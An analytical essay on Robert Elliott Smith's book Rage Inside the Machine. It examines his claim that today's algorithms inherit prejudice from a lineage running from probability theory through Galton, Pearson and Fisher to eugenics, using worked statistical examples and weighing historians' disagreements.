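# Robert Elliott Smith's history of algorithms, from probability theory to eugenics

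## The book, its author and its thesis

*Rage Inside the Machine* (2019) is a book about prejudice in computer systems by Robert Elliott Smith, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who grew up in Alabama and made his later career in Britain. Its subtitle is *The Prejudice of Algorithms, and How to Stop the Internet Making Bigots of Us All*. An algorithm is a series of steps for turning an input into an output, such as long division or the program that ranks posts on a social network. Smith argues that programs like the latter treat people in prejudiced ways partly because of where their methods came from. He traces their history from a sixteenth-century Italian's work on probability through Victorian statistics to eugenics, a term the English scientist Francis Galton coined for his programme for improving human populations by influencing who has children.

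That argument combines two questions: whether eugenics shaped the methods, and whether that origin makes today's AI biased. Evidence that settles the first may do very little to settle the second, so it helps to know exactly what Smith claims about each.

### From genetic algorithms to a book about people

Smith's speciality is evolutionary algorithms, programs that search for solutions by crudely imitating natural selection. The best-known type, the genetic algorithm, begins with a population of random candidate solutions, each written as a string of symbols. The program scores every candidate, copies the better ones more often, swaps pieces between the copies, makes a few random changes and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations. Over time the population tends to fill with near-copies of one winner, which usually suits an engineer who wants a single best design.

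In his early research, Smith studied genetic algorithms that have to find a whole population of structures that do a job together. Forrest, Perelson and Smith (1992) analysed such algorithms using a simplified model of an immune system, in which the program evolves a set of "antibodies" to match a range of targets. Identical antibodies, however good, would leave most of the targets unmatched, so the algorithm has to maintain variety. In *Rage Inside the Machine* (2019), Smith turns this idea into an argument about society. Cory Doctorow, reviewing the book for Boing Boing, traces its lesson that diversity is more robust than monoculture directly to this technical work.

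Smith has held academic and commercial posts. He has been an associate professor of engineering at the University of Alabama, director of a computing centre at the University of the West of England, and a senior research fellow at University College London (UCL), and has done work for the US Navy, Boeing, Airbus and BT, according to Digital Catapult (2021), a British technology centre that hired him as its head of AI. He also co-founded BOXARR, which sells software for modelling complicated systems. When *Rage Inside the Machine* appeared, he was BOXARR's chief technology officer and worked part-time at UCL, according to the author biography that booksellers printed with the book.

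Smith sees the company and the book as one project, and explains why in a 2019 blog post, *A.I.: Airplanes and Interdependencies*, about the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. To keep up with Airbus, Boeing had fitted more efficient engines to an old design. The engines sat further forward and higher, which tended to make the nose rise, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down based on readings from a single angle sensor. It left the software out of the crew's manual. Investigators had not finished when Smith wrote, and he was careful not to name a cause. He was interested in how the market, the aerodynamics, the software and the pilots' training all depended on one another. The book approaches prejudice in much the same way, and Smith is more interested in how the parts came to fit together than in finding a culprit.

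None of this is training in history, and Smith's technical research does not test his historical thesis. *When facts fail* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to the book's subject, with a model of how opinions spread through a social network. Most people in the model update their beliefs fairly when new information arrives, but a minority reject whatever conflicts with what they already think. This minority is enough to produce permanent polarisation. The polarisation therefore comes from human stubbornness passed along a network, which is not the cause the book looks for.

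Smith's Alabama childhood is part of his explanation for writing the book. Byte the Book's author profile, *Robert Elliott Smith*, links his view of algorithmic bias to his years there during desegregation bussing, when American school districts bussed children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix Black and white pupils. Doctorow describes the book as partly a memoir of growing up white in the South just after Jim Crow, the system of laws that had enforced racial segregation. Smith's childhood gives background to the thesis but is not evidence for it.

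UCL was another, more awkward link to the subject. As the mathematician Aubrey Clayton recounts in *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* (2020), the college was a leading centre of the eugenics movement in the early twentieth century, through Galton and the statisticians Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher. In early 2018, the year before Smith's book came out, UCL officials learned that "race scientists" and neo-Nazis had been meeting on its premises for four years as the London Conference on Intelligence.

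### How the book is laid out

Bloomsbury Business published the book in Britain in June 2019 and in the United States that August. It has 330 pages and twelve chapters, the first called "Mechanisms of morality" and the last "Gods and monsters".

Judging by their titles, chapters three to five, from "The death of uncertainty" to "AIQ", cover the line from probability to eugenics and intelligence tests. Chapter two probably goes further back, since "Doctor Illuminatus" was the honorific of Ramon Llull, a medieval philosopher from Majorca who built paper wheels for combining concepts mechanically. "Women's work" seems to cover women's part in the origins of computing. Smith gave a school talk on that subject in March 2019 and, when announcing it, said the book covers some of the same ground. He also noted that women's share of computer science graduates had fallen from around 40 per cent in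 the late 1980s to 18 per cent. The eugenics story takes up perhaps a quarter of the chapters. The later chapters, on complexity and diversity, are closer to Smith's own research.

### The statistical terms

Most of the history relies on three statistical ideas. The normal distribution is a bell-shaped curve in which most values lie near the average and fewer and fewer lie further out on either side. The mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, determine its shape. About 68 per cent of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. Scientists first used the curve to describe measurement errors and later applied it to human traits such as height.

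Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measured quantities vary together in a straight-line relation. To compute it, restate each measurement as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean, multiply the two figures for each person, and average the products:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,i}$$

If tall people in a group also tend to be heavy, most of the products are positive and so is $r$. A value of zero means there is no straight-line relation, though a curved one may still exist.

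Regression predicts one quantity from others. With a single predictor, and both quantities in standard units, the best straight-line prediction is $\hat{z}_y = r\,z_x$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. If the heights of parents and their adult children correlate at 0.5, parents who are two standard deviations above average will have children who are, on average, one above. The prediction falls back towards the mean, and the name "regression" comes from Galton's study of this effect in inherited height. Modern versions use many predictors at once. A lender's program might combine income, address and past repayments to estimate the chance that a borrower will default.

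That last case also illustrates simplification, which means replacing a person or situation with a limited set of categories and quantities that an algorithm can process. The lender's program uses only three fields in the borrower's record.

Most people who use these tools learn them as pure mathematics. The statistician Jiadong Mao, in *How statistical is eugenics?* (2026), recalls long thinking of them as abstractions that came out of the internal logic of probability theory. Regression, for instance, can be derived from the two-variable version of the bell curve without mentioning Galton. In his book, Smith objects to this kind of education. He says students of literature, art or music learn the works together with their period, but students of AI learn its theories as if they were "abstract, unassailable truths". He thinks nobody can understand algorithms without acknowledging the assumptions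 they contain from a particular time and place.

### What Smith claims

The publisher's summary of Smith's book gives two familiar explanations of machine bigotry: that programmers build their own prejudices into the software, and that "dark forces" use the internet to manipulate the public. It then suggests that something in the technology itself may contribute. The description of Smith's August 2019 lecture at Google, also called *Rage Inside The Machine*, adds prejudiced data as another possible cause. A program that learns from records of unfair decisions will learn to repeat them, and most engineers would probably think of this explanation first. Smith does not deny any of these explanations, but asks whether they are "just" the cause or whether there is more.

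Smith put the point most neatly in early 2019, in reply to the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had said that algorithms automate the assumptions of the people who make them. He agreed entirely, but added that the danger also lies in "the inherent way that algorithms simplify and categorise people", and in the historical link between such quantification and prejudice. His sentence contains three claims. One is about what algorithms are, and the other two, which are of very different strength, are about where they came from.

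Smith's point about simplification does not depend on the history, including Galton's part in it. A program can only work on what someone has encoded for it, so any algorithm that handles people must leave out most of each person. At a talk in Sydney with the law lecturer Katharine Kemp, *AI and the bias of machines*, Smith put it personally: "I'm not just an algorithm and neither are you." *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) reaches a related conclusion without using history. It argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, not just their data, which is a disputed claim. It supports this by clarifying the terms and examining statistical biases that machine-learning researchers already know about. A learning program has to favour some patterns over others to handle cases it has not seen before.

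Smith's historical thesis is the lineage claim, that the techniques people once used to simplify and rank one another are direct ancestors of those in today's algorithms. The phrase "direct ancestors" comes from his February 2019 blog post about President Trump's executive order on AI, where he applied it to scientific techniques long tied to simplifying people and extended the claim to today's AI. Historians can check the claim by finding out who devised a method and for what purpose, and then tracing its use into computing. A resemblance between an old formula and a new one would not be enough to show direct descent.

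With the inheritance claim, Smith goes further and argues that this ancestry helps to explain bias in present AI. He was already making this claim in autumn 2017, when he announced a London talk and described hidden biases in algorithms that "descend from the history of science in deep and largely hidden ways". A few weeks later, in a review of a friend's book about the Renaissance, he credited Gerolamo Cardano with inventing probability in 1564 and added that the invention had led, "by a largely unseen route", to eugenics and eventually to online algorithmic bias. He hoped to trace that route in his own writing. The Science Focus podcast *Are algorithms inherently biased* advertised its interview with him as an explanation of why algorithmic bias has a "dark history" in eugenics.

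Only the passage on teaching comes from the book. The rest of this wording comes from Smith's blog, his talks and the publicity around them. Such remarks are less precise than a chapter has to be, and it would be unfair to treat a parenthetical comment in a book review as his considered argument.

Still, the inheritance claim has a difficulty that more careful wording would not remove. A correlation of 0.5 is the same number whether a eugenicist or an astronomer worked out the formula. If a method's origin is to affect what the method does now, something other than the formula must have been passed on with it. Smith's complaint about teaching suggests the best candidate, which is assumptions, such as that a single scale can rank human minds or that distance from the average measures worth. The version of the claim worth testing is that later users adopted such assumptions along with the method,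 were never taught that they were choices, and so use the method differently today than they otherwise would.

In the February 2019 post, Smith also makes a shorter argument that prejudging people requires reducing them to categories and quantities. That may well be true, but it does not follow that whoever reduces people to categories prejudges them. A hospital that sorts patients by blood group, for example, simplifies them drastically without wronging anyone. Smith seems to see this, because he says only that algorithms are "far too easily tied" to prejudice. He also concedes, though his more sensational publicity omits it, that with appropriate human caution these techniques have been "a valuable part of social science", even if they have often drifted into the service of intolerance and hate.

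Smith's call for caution is partly technical. He wants algorithms that promote diversity and adaptability instead of "rigid and simple-minded optimization", which is close to what he, Forrest and Perelson were working on in 1992. Like eugenics, evolutionary algorithms take their central idea from Darwin's century. If Smith can use that idea against prejudice, then a method's origins alone don't determine how people use it.

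## Smith's lineage, step by step

Smith draws some of the links in this history himself, but historians have to supply the rest, including most of the mathematics. In his shorter pieces, he connects Cardano's work on probability with eugenics, and Victorian criminology with face recognition. In *Refs*, his reading list for the book, he credits Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, a critical history of attempts to measure intelligence. He writes there that one of his goals was to connect Gould's ideas to "our current algorithmic world".

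### Mechanical reasoning and chance

Ramon Llull (1232–1316), the likely subject of Smith's second chapter, wanted to convert unbelievers by argument instead of by crusade, and he designed what *The Perpetual Quest for a Truth Machine* (Nautilus) calls a sort of logic machine. In its later versions, he assigned nine letters to nine attributes of God, such as goodness, greatness and eternity, which can form 36 pairs. A reader turned the paper wheels to line up a combination, then had to reason from it unaided, arguing for instance that God's goodness is great.

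Llull had reduced theology to a short list of symbols. The German philosopher Leibniz took up the idea in 1666 and hoped that people would one day settle disputes by calculating. Later logicians pursued that ambition in work that led towards computing. None of this involves chance, though, and the line Smith traces to eugenics begins with Cardano.

Cardano was a physician and a keen gambler. Tom Chivers, in a book excerpt reprinted in (Roughly) Daily's *Chance, too, which seems to rush along with slack reins* (2024), describes Cardano's attempt to work out the odds of rolling at least one six in four rolls of a die. Cardano made mistakes like adding the one-in-six chance for each roll, which gives two-thirds for four rolls. By the same rule, a six would be certain in six rolls, which is false. The correct method is to calculate the chance of rolling no sixes, $(5/6)^4$ or about 48 per cent,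 and subtract it from 100 per cent, which gives about 52 per cent.

Cardano's book on dice was not published until 1663, so most histories of probability start in 1654 with the mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat. *Does God Play Dice?* recounts that the Chevalier de Méré, a habitual gambler, took his questions to Pascal, who consulted Fermat. Devlin writes in *The Unfinished Game* that until then, scholars generally thought nobody could calculate how likely a future event was.

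Pascal and Fermat solved a problem about a game that stops early. Suppose two players stake 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. How should they divide the money?

Pascal looked one round ahead. If the leader wins the next round, he takes 64 coins. If he loses it, the score is two all and a fair split gives him 32. The two results are equally likely, so his share is

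$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 64 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 32 = 48.$$

Fermat counted cases instead. Two more rounds would settle the game, and the leader could win both, only the first, only the second, or neither. He takes the pot in three of these four cases, so his share is three-quarters of 64, which is again 48. The players would stop if he won the first round, but Fermat counts the second round anyway so that the four cases are equally likely.

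Both methods need a complete list of the ways the game can go and a known chance for each. They work only if no player cheats, loses his nerve or improves with practice. Pascal and Fermat represented the two gamblers by only a score and a fair coin, which left out nothing that matters in a game of pure chance.

Later writers applied the same arithmetic to human judgement. *The Empire of Chance*, Towards Data Science's notes on a history of the subject, dates this "classical" period of probability from 1660 to 1840. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet used probability to study juries. If each of three jurors has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the right verdict, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. These assumptions are much harder to accept than Pascal's, because jurors hear the same evidence and talk to one another, and nobody knows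 how often a particular juror is right. Condorcet's younger contemporary Laplace still described probability theory as common sense reduced to calculation.

Smith objects to this move from dice to judgement, which probably explains the title of his third chapter, "The death of uncertainty". His discussion paper *Idealizations of uncertainty, and lessons from artificial intelligence* (2015) starts from a distinction associated with the economist Frank Knight, between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. A casino faces risk, while someone founding a company in an industry that does not exist yet faces uncertainty, because they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give each one a probability. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage got round the difficulty by treating rational people as if they had a personal probability for every event. Smith complains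 that this puts numbers on something Knight had defined as unquantifiable.

In the revised paper, Smith (2016) finds the same habit in AI, which relies on "fully enumerable spaces of future possibilities" that a program can search. He expects decisions made only by fixed rules or probabilities to be brittle, failing badly when something outside those spaces happens. In *Uncertainty has become a Wishful Mnemonic*, a blog post about the paper, he argues that programmers have applied the word "uncertainty" to a computation before anyone has shown that it resembles human uncertainty.

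He also concedes that an engineer need not care whether people really think in probabilities, as long as the system does something useful and a person stands between it and the real decision. An economist modelling people does have to care. Savage's defenders could reply that his theory describes how people ought to reason, so evidence about how they actually reason would not refute it. But they would still need a source for the list of outcomes.

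One way to complete the list is to stop people from doing anything that is not on it. In his review of *Rage Inside the Machine*, Cory Doctorow reports that Smith accuses designers of making prediction work on a large scale this way, by penalising people who stray from the options their algorithms can handle.

### Populations and the bell curve

Astronomers used the bell curve to describe errors in measuring a star's position. In the nineteenth century, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied it to people. Mao describes how he fitted it to heights and chest measurements, then to rates of drunkenness, insanity, suicide and crime. From these he derived the "average man", who corresponded to the star's true position, while everyone else was, in effect, an error. An interview in Cabinet's *The Average* (2004) describes this average as representing "nature's intention", with vice at both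 extremes.

One critic pointed out that the average of several right-angled triangles need not be right-angled. For example, averaging the corresponding sides of a 3, 4, 5 triangle and a 5, 12, 13 triangle gives 4, 8, 9, which is not right-angled because $4^2 + 8^2$ is 80 and $9^2$ is 81. Similarly, a person assembled from average measurements might be impossible.

Quetelet's followers also reified statistical summaries, mistakenly treating them as real things with causal power. Mao describes one who found two peaks in the heights of conscripts from a French region and concluded that two races, Celts and Burgundians, lived there. The Italian statistician Livi later showed that the second peak came from rounding errors in converting centimetres to inches.

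Quetelet treated variation as error, but Darwin saw it as the raw material of evolution. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population, left unchecked, grows faster than its food supply. Darwin read him in 1838 and reasoned that if more animals and plants are born than can survive, those with helpful differences will leave more offspring. Malthus's influence on Darwin is standard history that does not depend on Smith, and Darwin recorded it in his autobiography. Francis Galton, Darwin's half-cousin, added a single scale of merit, which natural selection does not need, since a trait that helps in one place may do harm in another.

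In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton divided the bell curve into fourteen grades, seven on each side of the average, with a special class for the most exceptional people. Mitchell notes in *Francis Galton's Hereditary Genius, 1869 & 1892* that Galton claimed to be the first to bring the "law of deviation from an average" into discussions of heredity. He counted about one man in 4,000 as eminent, a proportion he took from a biographical reference work. Of 286 judges, more than 100 had at least one eminent relative. By Mao's figures, 36 per cent of sons were eminent, compared with about 4.5 per cent of uncles.

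Galton read this decline as a sign of inheritance, but we would also expect it if powerful men helped their sons most. He anticipated this objection and argued, among other replies, that popes had given their adopted sons enormous advantages, yet these men had seldom achieved lasting distinction. The comparison is ingenious but provides far too little evidence to support a theory of human ability.

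By 1890 Galton was openly bored by Quetelet's average man, whom he called "morally and intellectually an uninteresting being". Jim Endersby quotes the remark in *A Guinea Pig's History of Biology*, excerpted on Victorian Web. People were also hard to study. In 1884 Galton offered £500 in prizes for completed copies of a fifty-page questionnaire on family health and heredity, but received only 150 replies.

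Height was easier to measure than talent. Galton tabulated the heights of more than 900 adult children against the average height of their two parents, after scaling up the women's figures. He wanted to know why the spread of heights in a population stays roughly constant. If children simply scattered around their parents' height, every generation would be more spread out than the last. He found instead that

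$$\text{children's average deviation} \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\times\text{parents' deviation},$$

where a deviation is a distance from the population mean. Parents 3 inches above the mean had children who averaged 2 inches above it. The shrinkage offsets the new scatter, and the spread holds steady. (The two-thirds is a slope in inches. The average of two parents varies less than one person's height does, so the correlation comes out lower, at a little under 0.5.)

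Galton's table also gives a slope of about one-third in the other direction, from children to parents. Children 3 inches above the mean had parents who averaged only about 1 inch above it. Regression to the mean appears wherever two quantities correlate imperfectly. It cannot be a force that acts down the generations, because it also runs from children to parents, and children cannot influence their parents' height. Galton still treated it as a law of heredity and, on thin evidence, became convinced that the same two-thirds applied to exam marks, artistic ability and moral character. *From Eugenics to Targeted Advertising*, published by Literary Hub, notes that this law was unwelcome to anyone hoping to breed exceptional people.

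The link between correlation and eugenics is the strongest in Smith's lineage, because Francis Galton both devised the technique and founded the programme he wanted it for. Karl Pearson turned Galton's work into the modern mathematics of correlation. When Galton died in 1911, he left £15,000, more than £3 million in today's money, for a eugenics laboratory and a professorship at UCL. Pearson was the first to hold the chair.

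### Intelligence as an axis

Late in the nineteenth century, researchers began to treat intelligence as a "singular, measurable quality", in the words of Unseen Histories' *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan*. Earlier writers had spoken more loosely of genius, wit or talent. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability contributed to all their marks. His work led to factor analysis, a family of methods that explain correlations among many measurements by a few underlying quantities.

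Smith pictures this as a "cloud" of exam results with one dominant axis. With three exams, each pupil is a point on a three-dimensional graph, with one dimension per exam. If the marks were unrelated, the points would form a round ball. When the marks correlate, the ball stretches into a rugby ball, and its long direction is the dominant axis. Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of factor analysis that Gould discusses at length, finds that direction.

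Suppose each pair of exams correlates at 0.5. Put the marks in standard units, so that each exam has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 and the three together have 3. The table of correlations is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The long axis gives the three exams equal weight, and the variance along it is the sum of any row, $1+0.5+0.5=2$. The variance along each of the two remaining directions is 0.5, so one number per pupil captures two-thirds of all the variation in the three exams. People can easily be tempted to name that number "intelligence" and then say that pupils do well because they have a lot of it.

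The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this does not follow. Suppose that exam performance depends on 400 small, independent causes of equal strength, such as a good memory for dates, a quiet bedroom or a patient teacher. Each exam draws on 200 of them at random. Any two exams will then have about 100 causes in common, and their correlation will be

$$r=\frac{100}{200}=0.5.$$

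That gives the same table as before, and so the same axis, which again accounts for two-thirds of the variance, even though the model includes no general ability. Thomson made his point with artificial test scores he generated by throwing dice.

Spearman's idea still has defenders, including the psychologist Richard Haier. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Richard Haier*, he says that the general factor appears in all cultures and with any battery of mental tests, and is not a statistical artefact. Thomson could have accepted that the pattern is universal, because his argument was about its cause. But he did not disprove that a single ability produces it. Since the correlations fit both explanations, defenders of Spearman's need another kind of evidence, and still more to show that the ability is inherited.

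Pearson published the geometry of best-fitting axes in 1901. The American statistician Harold Hotelling developed it into principal component analysis (PCA) in 1933, using children's reading and arithmetic tests as an example. Machine learning students still learn PCA.

### Measuring faces

Smith connects this history to modern AI in an essay for the British magazine The Big Issue, *Face recognition tech is everywhere but it has prejudices*. He begins with the French police official Alphonse Bertillon, who in 1882 introduced the mug shot and a set of body measurements for identifying criminals. According to Smith, the prison at Leavenworth, Kansas, admitted a Black man named Will West in 1903 and found that it already held another Black man with the same name and measurements, though historians have questioned the story. Police forces soon replaced Bertillon's system with fingerprinting,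 which Galton had helped develop.

Smith blames such errors on the racial biases of the era, which he thinks the measurements reflected. The West case shows only that a few measurements may fail to distinguish two people. To show racial bias, Smith would need to know whether the system confused Black prisoners more often than white ones.

Smith's other example is the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso, who claimed to read a person's criminal potential from the face. Bertillon only wanted to know whether the man in front of him was the man in the file, which is the same kind of check a face-recognition camera performs at a railway station. A program that predicted dishonesty from a photograph would be attempting what Lombroso did, and it would fail even with perfect measurements if faces do not reveal character. Smith compares today's algorithms to the work of both men, saying they rely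 on simplified metrics "not unlike" theirs. He adds that the mathematics now hides the simplification, and that nobody can question an algorithm as they would an eyewitness.

"Not unlike" means only that two things are similar, whereas a lineage requires that one led to the other. There is better evidence for that than Smith gives in the essay. Bertillon took eleven measurements and sorted each into small, medium or large, which in principle allows $3^{11}$, or 177,147, combinations. But tall men tend to have long arms and big feet, so many combinations hardly ever occur. Galton objected that Bertillon had treated related measurements as if they were independent, and this was one of the problems that led him to the idea of correlation in 1888. In 1991, the American researchers Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland built a face-recognition program on PCA. It stored each face as a short list of positions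 along the main axes of a cloud of photographs, much as Hotelling had summarised schoolchildren. Later systems use neural networks, which learn their own measurements from examples.

### Economics and women's work

Smith also traces economics, from Adam Smith onwards, as a parallel case of simplification. He recommends Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth* for its account of the discipline's "physics envy". In his blog post on uncertainty, he complains that economists like rational decision-makers partly because they make the equations neater. He wants economists to deal less with "value" and more with human values.

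Smith wrote the chapter on women after reading Angela Saini's *Inferior*, a book about how scientists have misjudged women. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and many computers were women. Some worked for Pearson at UCL. One of them, Alice Lee, developed a way to estimate skull capacity from measurements of living people's heads and tried it on a group of leading anatomists. Several of the most distinguished had rather small skulls, which challenged colleagues' belief that women's smaller heads made them less intelligent.

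## What reviewers and historians make of the lineage

No professional historian seems to have reviewed *Rage Inside the Machine*. Its reviewers were mostly technologists and general readers, who enjoyed the history but did not check its accuracy.

Walid Magdy, a computer scientist, reviewed Smith's book in 2022 for *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines*, a journal in Smith's own field. He had expected a technical book but found one that ranged from al-Khwarizmi, the mathematician whose name gave us the word "algorithm", to Noam Chomsky's theory of language. He thought no other book on the subject had combined so much, and that a general reader could follow 80 per cent of it and skip the rest. He agreed with Smith that "intelligence" means something different in a machine, and that IQ tests and AI programs both simplify what people do, but he didn't ask whether one descends from the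 other.

Cory Doctorow goes further and accepts the lineage. He calls the stories of evolutionary theory and eugenics "inextricable", and says evolutionary algorithms have revived eugenic ideas about protecting the "best" people. He names nobody who has drawn that lesson from the algorithms, and it would be an odd one, since those Smith studied fail when they keep only copies of their best solutions. Doctorow also credits the Victorians with the "blind watchmaker", a phrase Richard Dawkins made famous in 1986. He was reviewing an argument about technology and power, and his mistake doesn't count against Smith, but his endorsement isn't evidence for the history.

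The Australian magazine Cosmos also reviewed the book warmly. Five early readers on NetGalley, where publishers hand out advance copies, were less sure, though none disputed Smith's history. They had an uncorrected proof, and one gave up halfway after two months because of the typing errors. Another said the errors made the mathematics hard to believe. One found Smith too gloomy about data analysis but probably right.

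Smith's website has a page of endorsements, *Praise for Rage Inside The Machine*, which should be treated as publicity rather than reviews. Contributors include David Goldberg, who wrote a well-known textbook on genetic algorithms, and the illusionist Derren Brown. Angela Saini, who has written a book on race science, also contributed, but her comment is about why the internet is so toxic.

Historians have been arguing about the same events for more than forty years, without reference to Smith, and they disagree.

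### Did eugenics shape Pearson's mathematics?

The best-known case that eugenics shaped statistics is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981). His earlier Edinburgh thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, argued that eugenics did much to establish statistics as a field with its own institutions. The book goes further, claiming that for Galton, Pearson and Fisher, eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content".

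His best example is a quarrel between Pearson and his former assistant George Udny Yule about tables with two rows and two columns. Suppose teachers rate 600 pairs of brothers as bright or dull, with these results:

| | Younger brother bright | Younger brother dull |
|---|---|---|
| Older brother bright | 200 | 100 |
| Older brother dull | 100 | 200 |

How alike are the brothers? Yule's coefficient compares the products of the two diagonals:

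$$Q=\frac{200\times200-100\times100}{200\times200+100\times100}=0.6.$$

Pearson's measure, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that "bright" and "dull" are two parts of a hidden bell curve of ability. It then asks what correlation between the brothers' hidden abilities would produce the table. When the dividing line falls in the middle of the curve, as here, the proportion of pairs in which both are bright is

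$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi},$$

and this equals the observed one-third when $r=0.5$. If we instead score bright as 1 and dull as 0 and compute an ordinary correlation, we get 0.33.

All three calculations are correct, but only Pearson's was designed to be compared with a correlation for height, which is about 0.5 between brothers. MacKenzie argues that Pearson wanted such comparisons for eugenic reasons, while Yule, who was no eugenicist, could do without the hidden curve. Yule pointed out that the curve makes little sense for some tables. Smallpox patients, for example, either die or survive, with no degrees in between.

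Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, describes a 1904 paper in which Pearson studied thousands of pairs of siblings and found that teachers' ratings of their mental traits correlated about as strongly as stature or eye colour. Pearson declared himself "literally forced" to conclude that people inherit mind and body with the same intensity. He ended the paper by recommending a change in "the relative fertility of the good and the bad stocks". The correlations did not compel either the conclusion or the recommendation, because siblings share a home as well as parents, and often a teacher's preconceptions about the family.

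Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, thinks MacKenzie treats two separate enterprises, biometrics and eugenics, as one. Pearson already had a laboratory for biometrics, the statistical study of living things, when he reluctantly took over Galton's eugenics office in 1907 as a favour. A year later he offered to step down, and told Galton that if both laboratories closed he would turn to astronomy with all his energy. The two laboratories had different staff, funds and journals, and when Pearson planned a shared building in 1912, he put them at opposite ends of the second floor. The eugenics staff spent most of their time drawing family pedigrees, some with as many as 400 relatives, and calculating death rates by insurers' methods, and used correlation only as a supplement.

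Magnello also says that Pearson wrote only 49 papers on eugenics, or 0.09 per cent of his publications. He would have had to publish more than 54,000 papers for that percentage to be right. She presumably means a proportion of 0.09, or about one paper in eleven, which is harder to dismiss.

A bigger problem with relying on the laboratories is their date. Pearson published his main paper on correlation in 1896, his chi-squared test in 1900 and his work on best-fitting axes in 1901, so where people sat in a building planned in 1912 can't show why he did any of it. For the 1890s, Magnello relies on Pearson's friendship with the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, whom he met in 1892. Biological measurements often form lopsided curves. Galton forced such data into a bell shape, while Pearson devised a family of lopsided curves to describe them, and the chi-squared test to check how well a curve fits.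 This work has no obvious eugenic purpose and is her best evidence.

Pearson's own testimony is unreliable. In a 1912 lecture, quoted in the teaching slides *Statistics and eugenics*, he said that showing that Darwinism applies to human problems "gave for many years the raison d'etre of my statistical work". But he had just become professor of eugenics and was speaking in the Eugenics Laboratory's own lecture series, so the remark is weaker support for MacKenzie than it seems. In 1930, when he asked the Drapers' Company to renew its grant for biometrics, he described his life's aim as applying "a novel calculus" to living forms. His account of Galton also changed. According to *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, he reacted cautiously to Galton's book *Natural Inheritance* in 1889 and gave it a more generous place in his career only in 1934.

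Theodore Porter's biography, *Karl Pearson: The Scientific Life in a Statistical Age* (2004), gives Pearson other motives. According to David's summary in *Karl Pearson* (2009), Pearson had worked on German folklore, socialism, law and the position of women before he chose a career in statistics at 35. Another review of Porter, Cantor's *Torn between the demonic and rational*, describes statistics as a haven for a man who wanted to suppress the more personal sides of his character. Pearson also had a philosophical reason to like correlation. He believed that science should describe and never explain, and correlation let him describe a relationship without mentioning causes. But *Karl Pearson and the History of Eugenics at UCL* criticises Porter for not properly explaining how Pearson's early years affected either his eugenics or his statistics.

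Pearson used correlation to argue for eugenics, whatever first drew him to it. In a 1910 lecture he compared correlations between siblings of 0.43 to 0.65 for physical traits, such as stature and eye colour, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.11 between home conditions and children's characteristics, such as between a father's wages and his child's weight. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. The comparison is unfair because the sibling correlations include any effect of growing up in the same home, while wages are only a proxy for what a home is like. Magnello agrees that Pearson put too much trust in his statistics here. *Karl Pearson and eugenics* (2013) makes a similar criticism of his study of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain.

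MacKenzie is therefore persuasive about the tetrachoric correlation but much less so about Pearson's mathematics as a whole. Clayton overreaches in the same direction. He writes that Pearson's only post at UCL was the eugenics chair, but Pearson had already been professor of applied mathematics there for 27 years. He also claims that the eugenicists deliberately made correlation easy to mistake for causation. But Clayton's own account sounds more like a discovery than a trick, because in it Galton started out looking for causes and gave up when he saw that his figures for parents and children worked just as well in reverse.

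### Fisher

Fisher probably matters more to today's AI than Galton or Pearson because of maximum likelihood, a method for choosing the model settings that would have made the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the probability of that sequence is $p^7(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the chance of heads, and it is highest at $p=0.7$. The first stage of training a language model does much the same with billions of settings and an enormous amount of text.

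Even MacKenzie doesn't think eugenics explains what was new in Fisher's statistics, conceding that the explanation "must, in general, be sought elsewhere". Edwards, a geneticist and former student of Fisher's, emphasizes this concession in *Hereditary Genius*, a 1981 review of MacKenzie's book. His own explanation is that Fisher was "very, very clever", which is of little help to a historian, but he also offers a better one. Fisher published maximum likelihood as a student, with little to justify it beyond intuition. In 1916 Pearson declined to print a note by Fisher and challenged him to defend a related method due to Gauss. Both men were eugenicists, but this dispute was not about eugenics. Edwards thinks it pushed Fisher to write his 1922 paper on the foundations of statistics, which supplied many of the subject's central ideas.

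Edwards is less convincing when he says that Fisher's eugenics grew out of his science "and not the other way round". He mentions that Fisher spent his school mathematics prizes on natural history books and gave a paper on heredity as a third-year undergraduate. But Fisher gave that paper to the Cambridge University Eugenics Society, and Mao notes that he was a founding member.

The dispute has since moved to Fisher's 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. In the early chapters, Fisher puts Darwin's theory into mathematics. In the last hundred pages or so, he blames the fall of civilisations on the poor having too many children and the better-off having too few. His remedy was a family allowance that rose with the parents' income. His daughter and biographer, Joan Fisher Box, wrote that he dictated the whole book to his wife in nine months, ending in June 1929, so his admirers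 could treat the eugenics as an afterthought.

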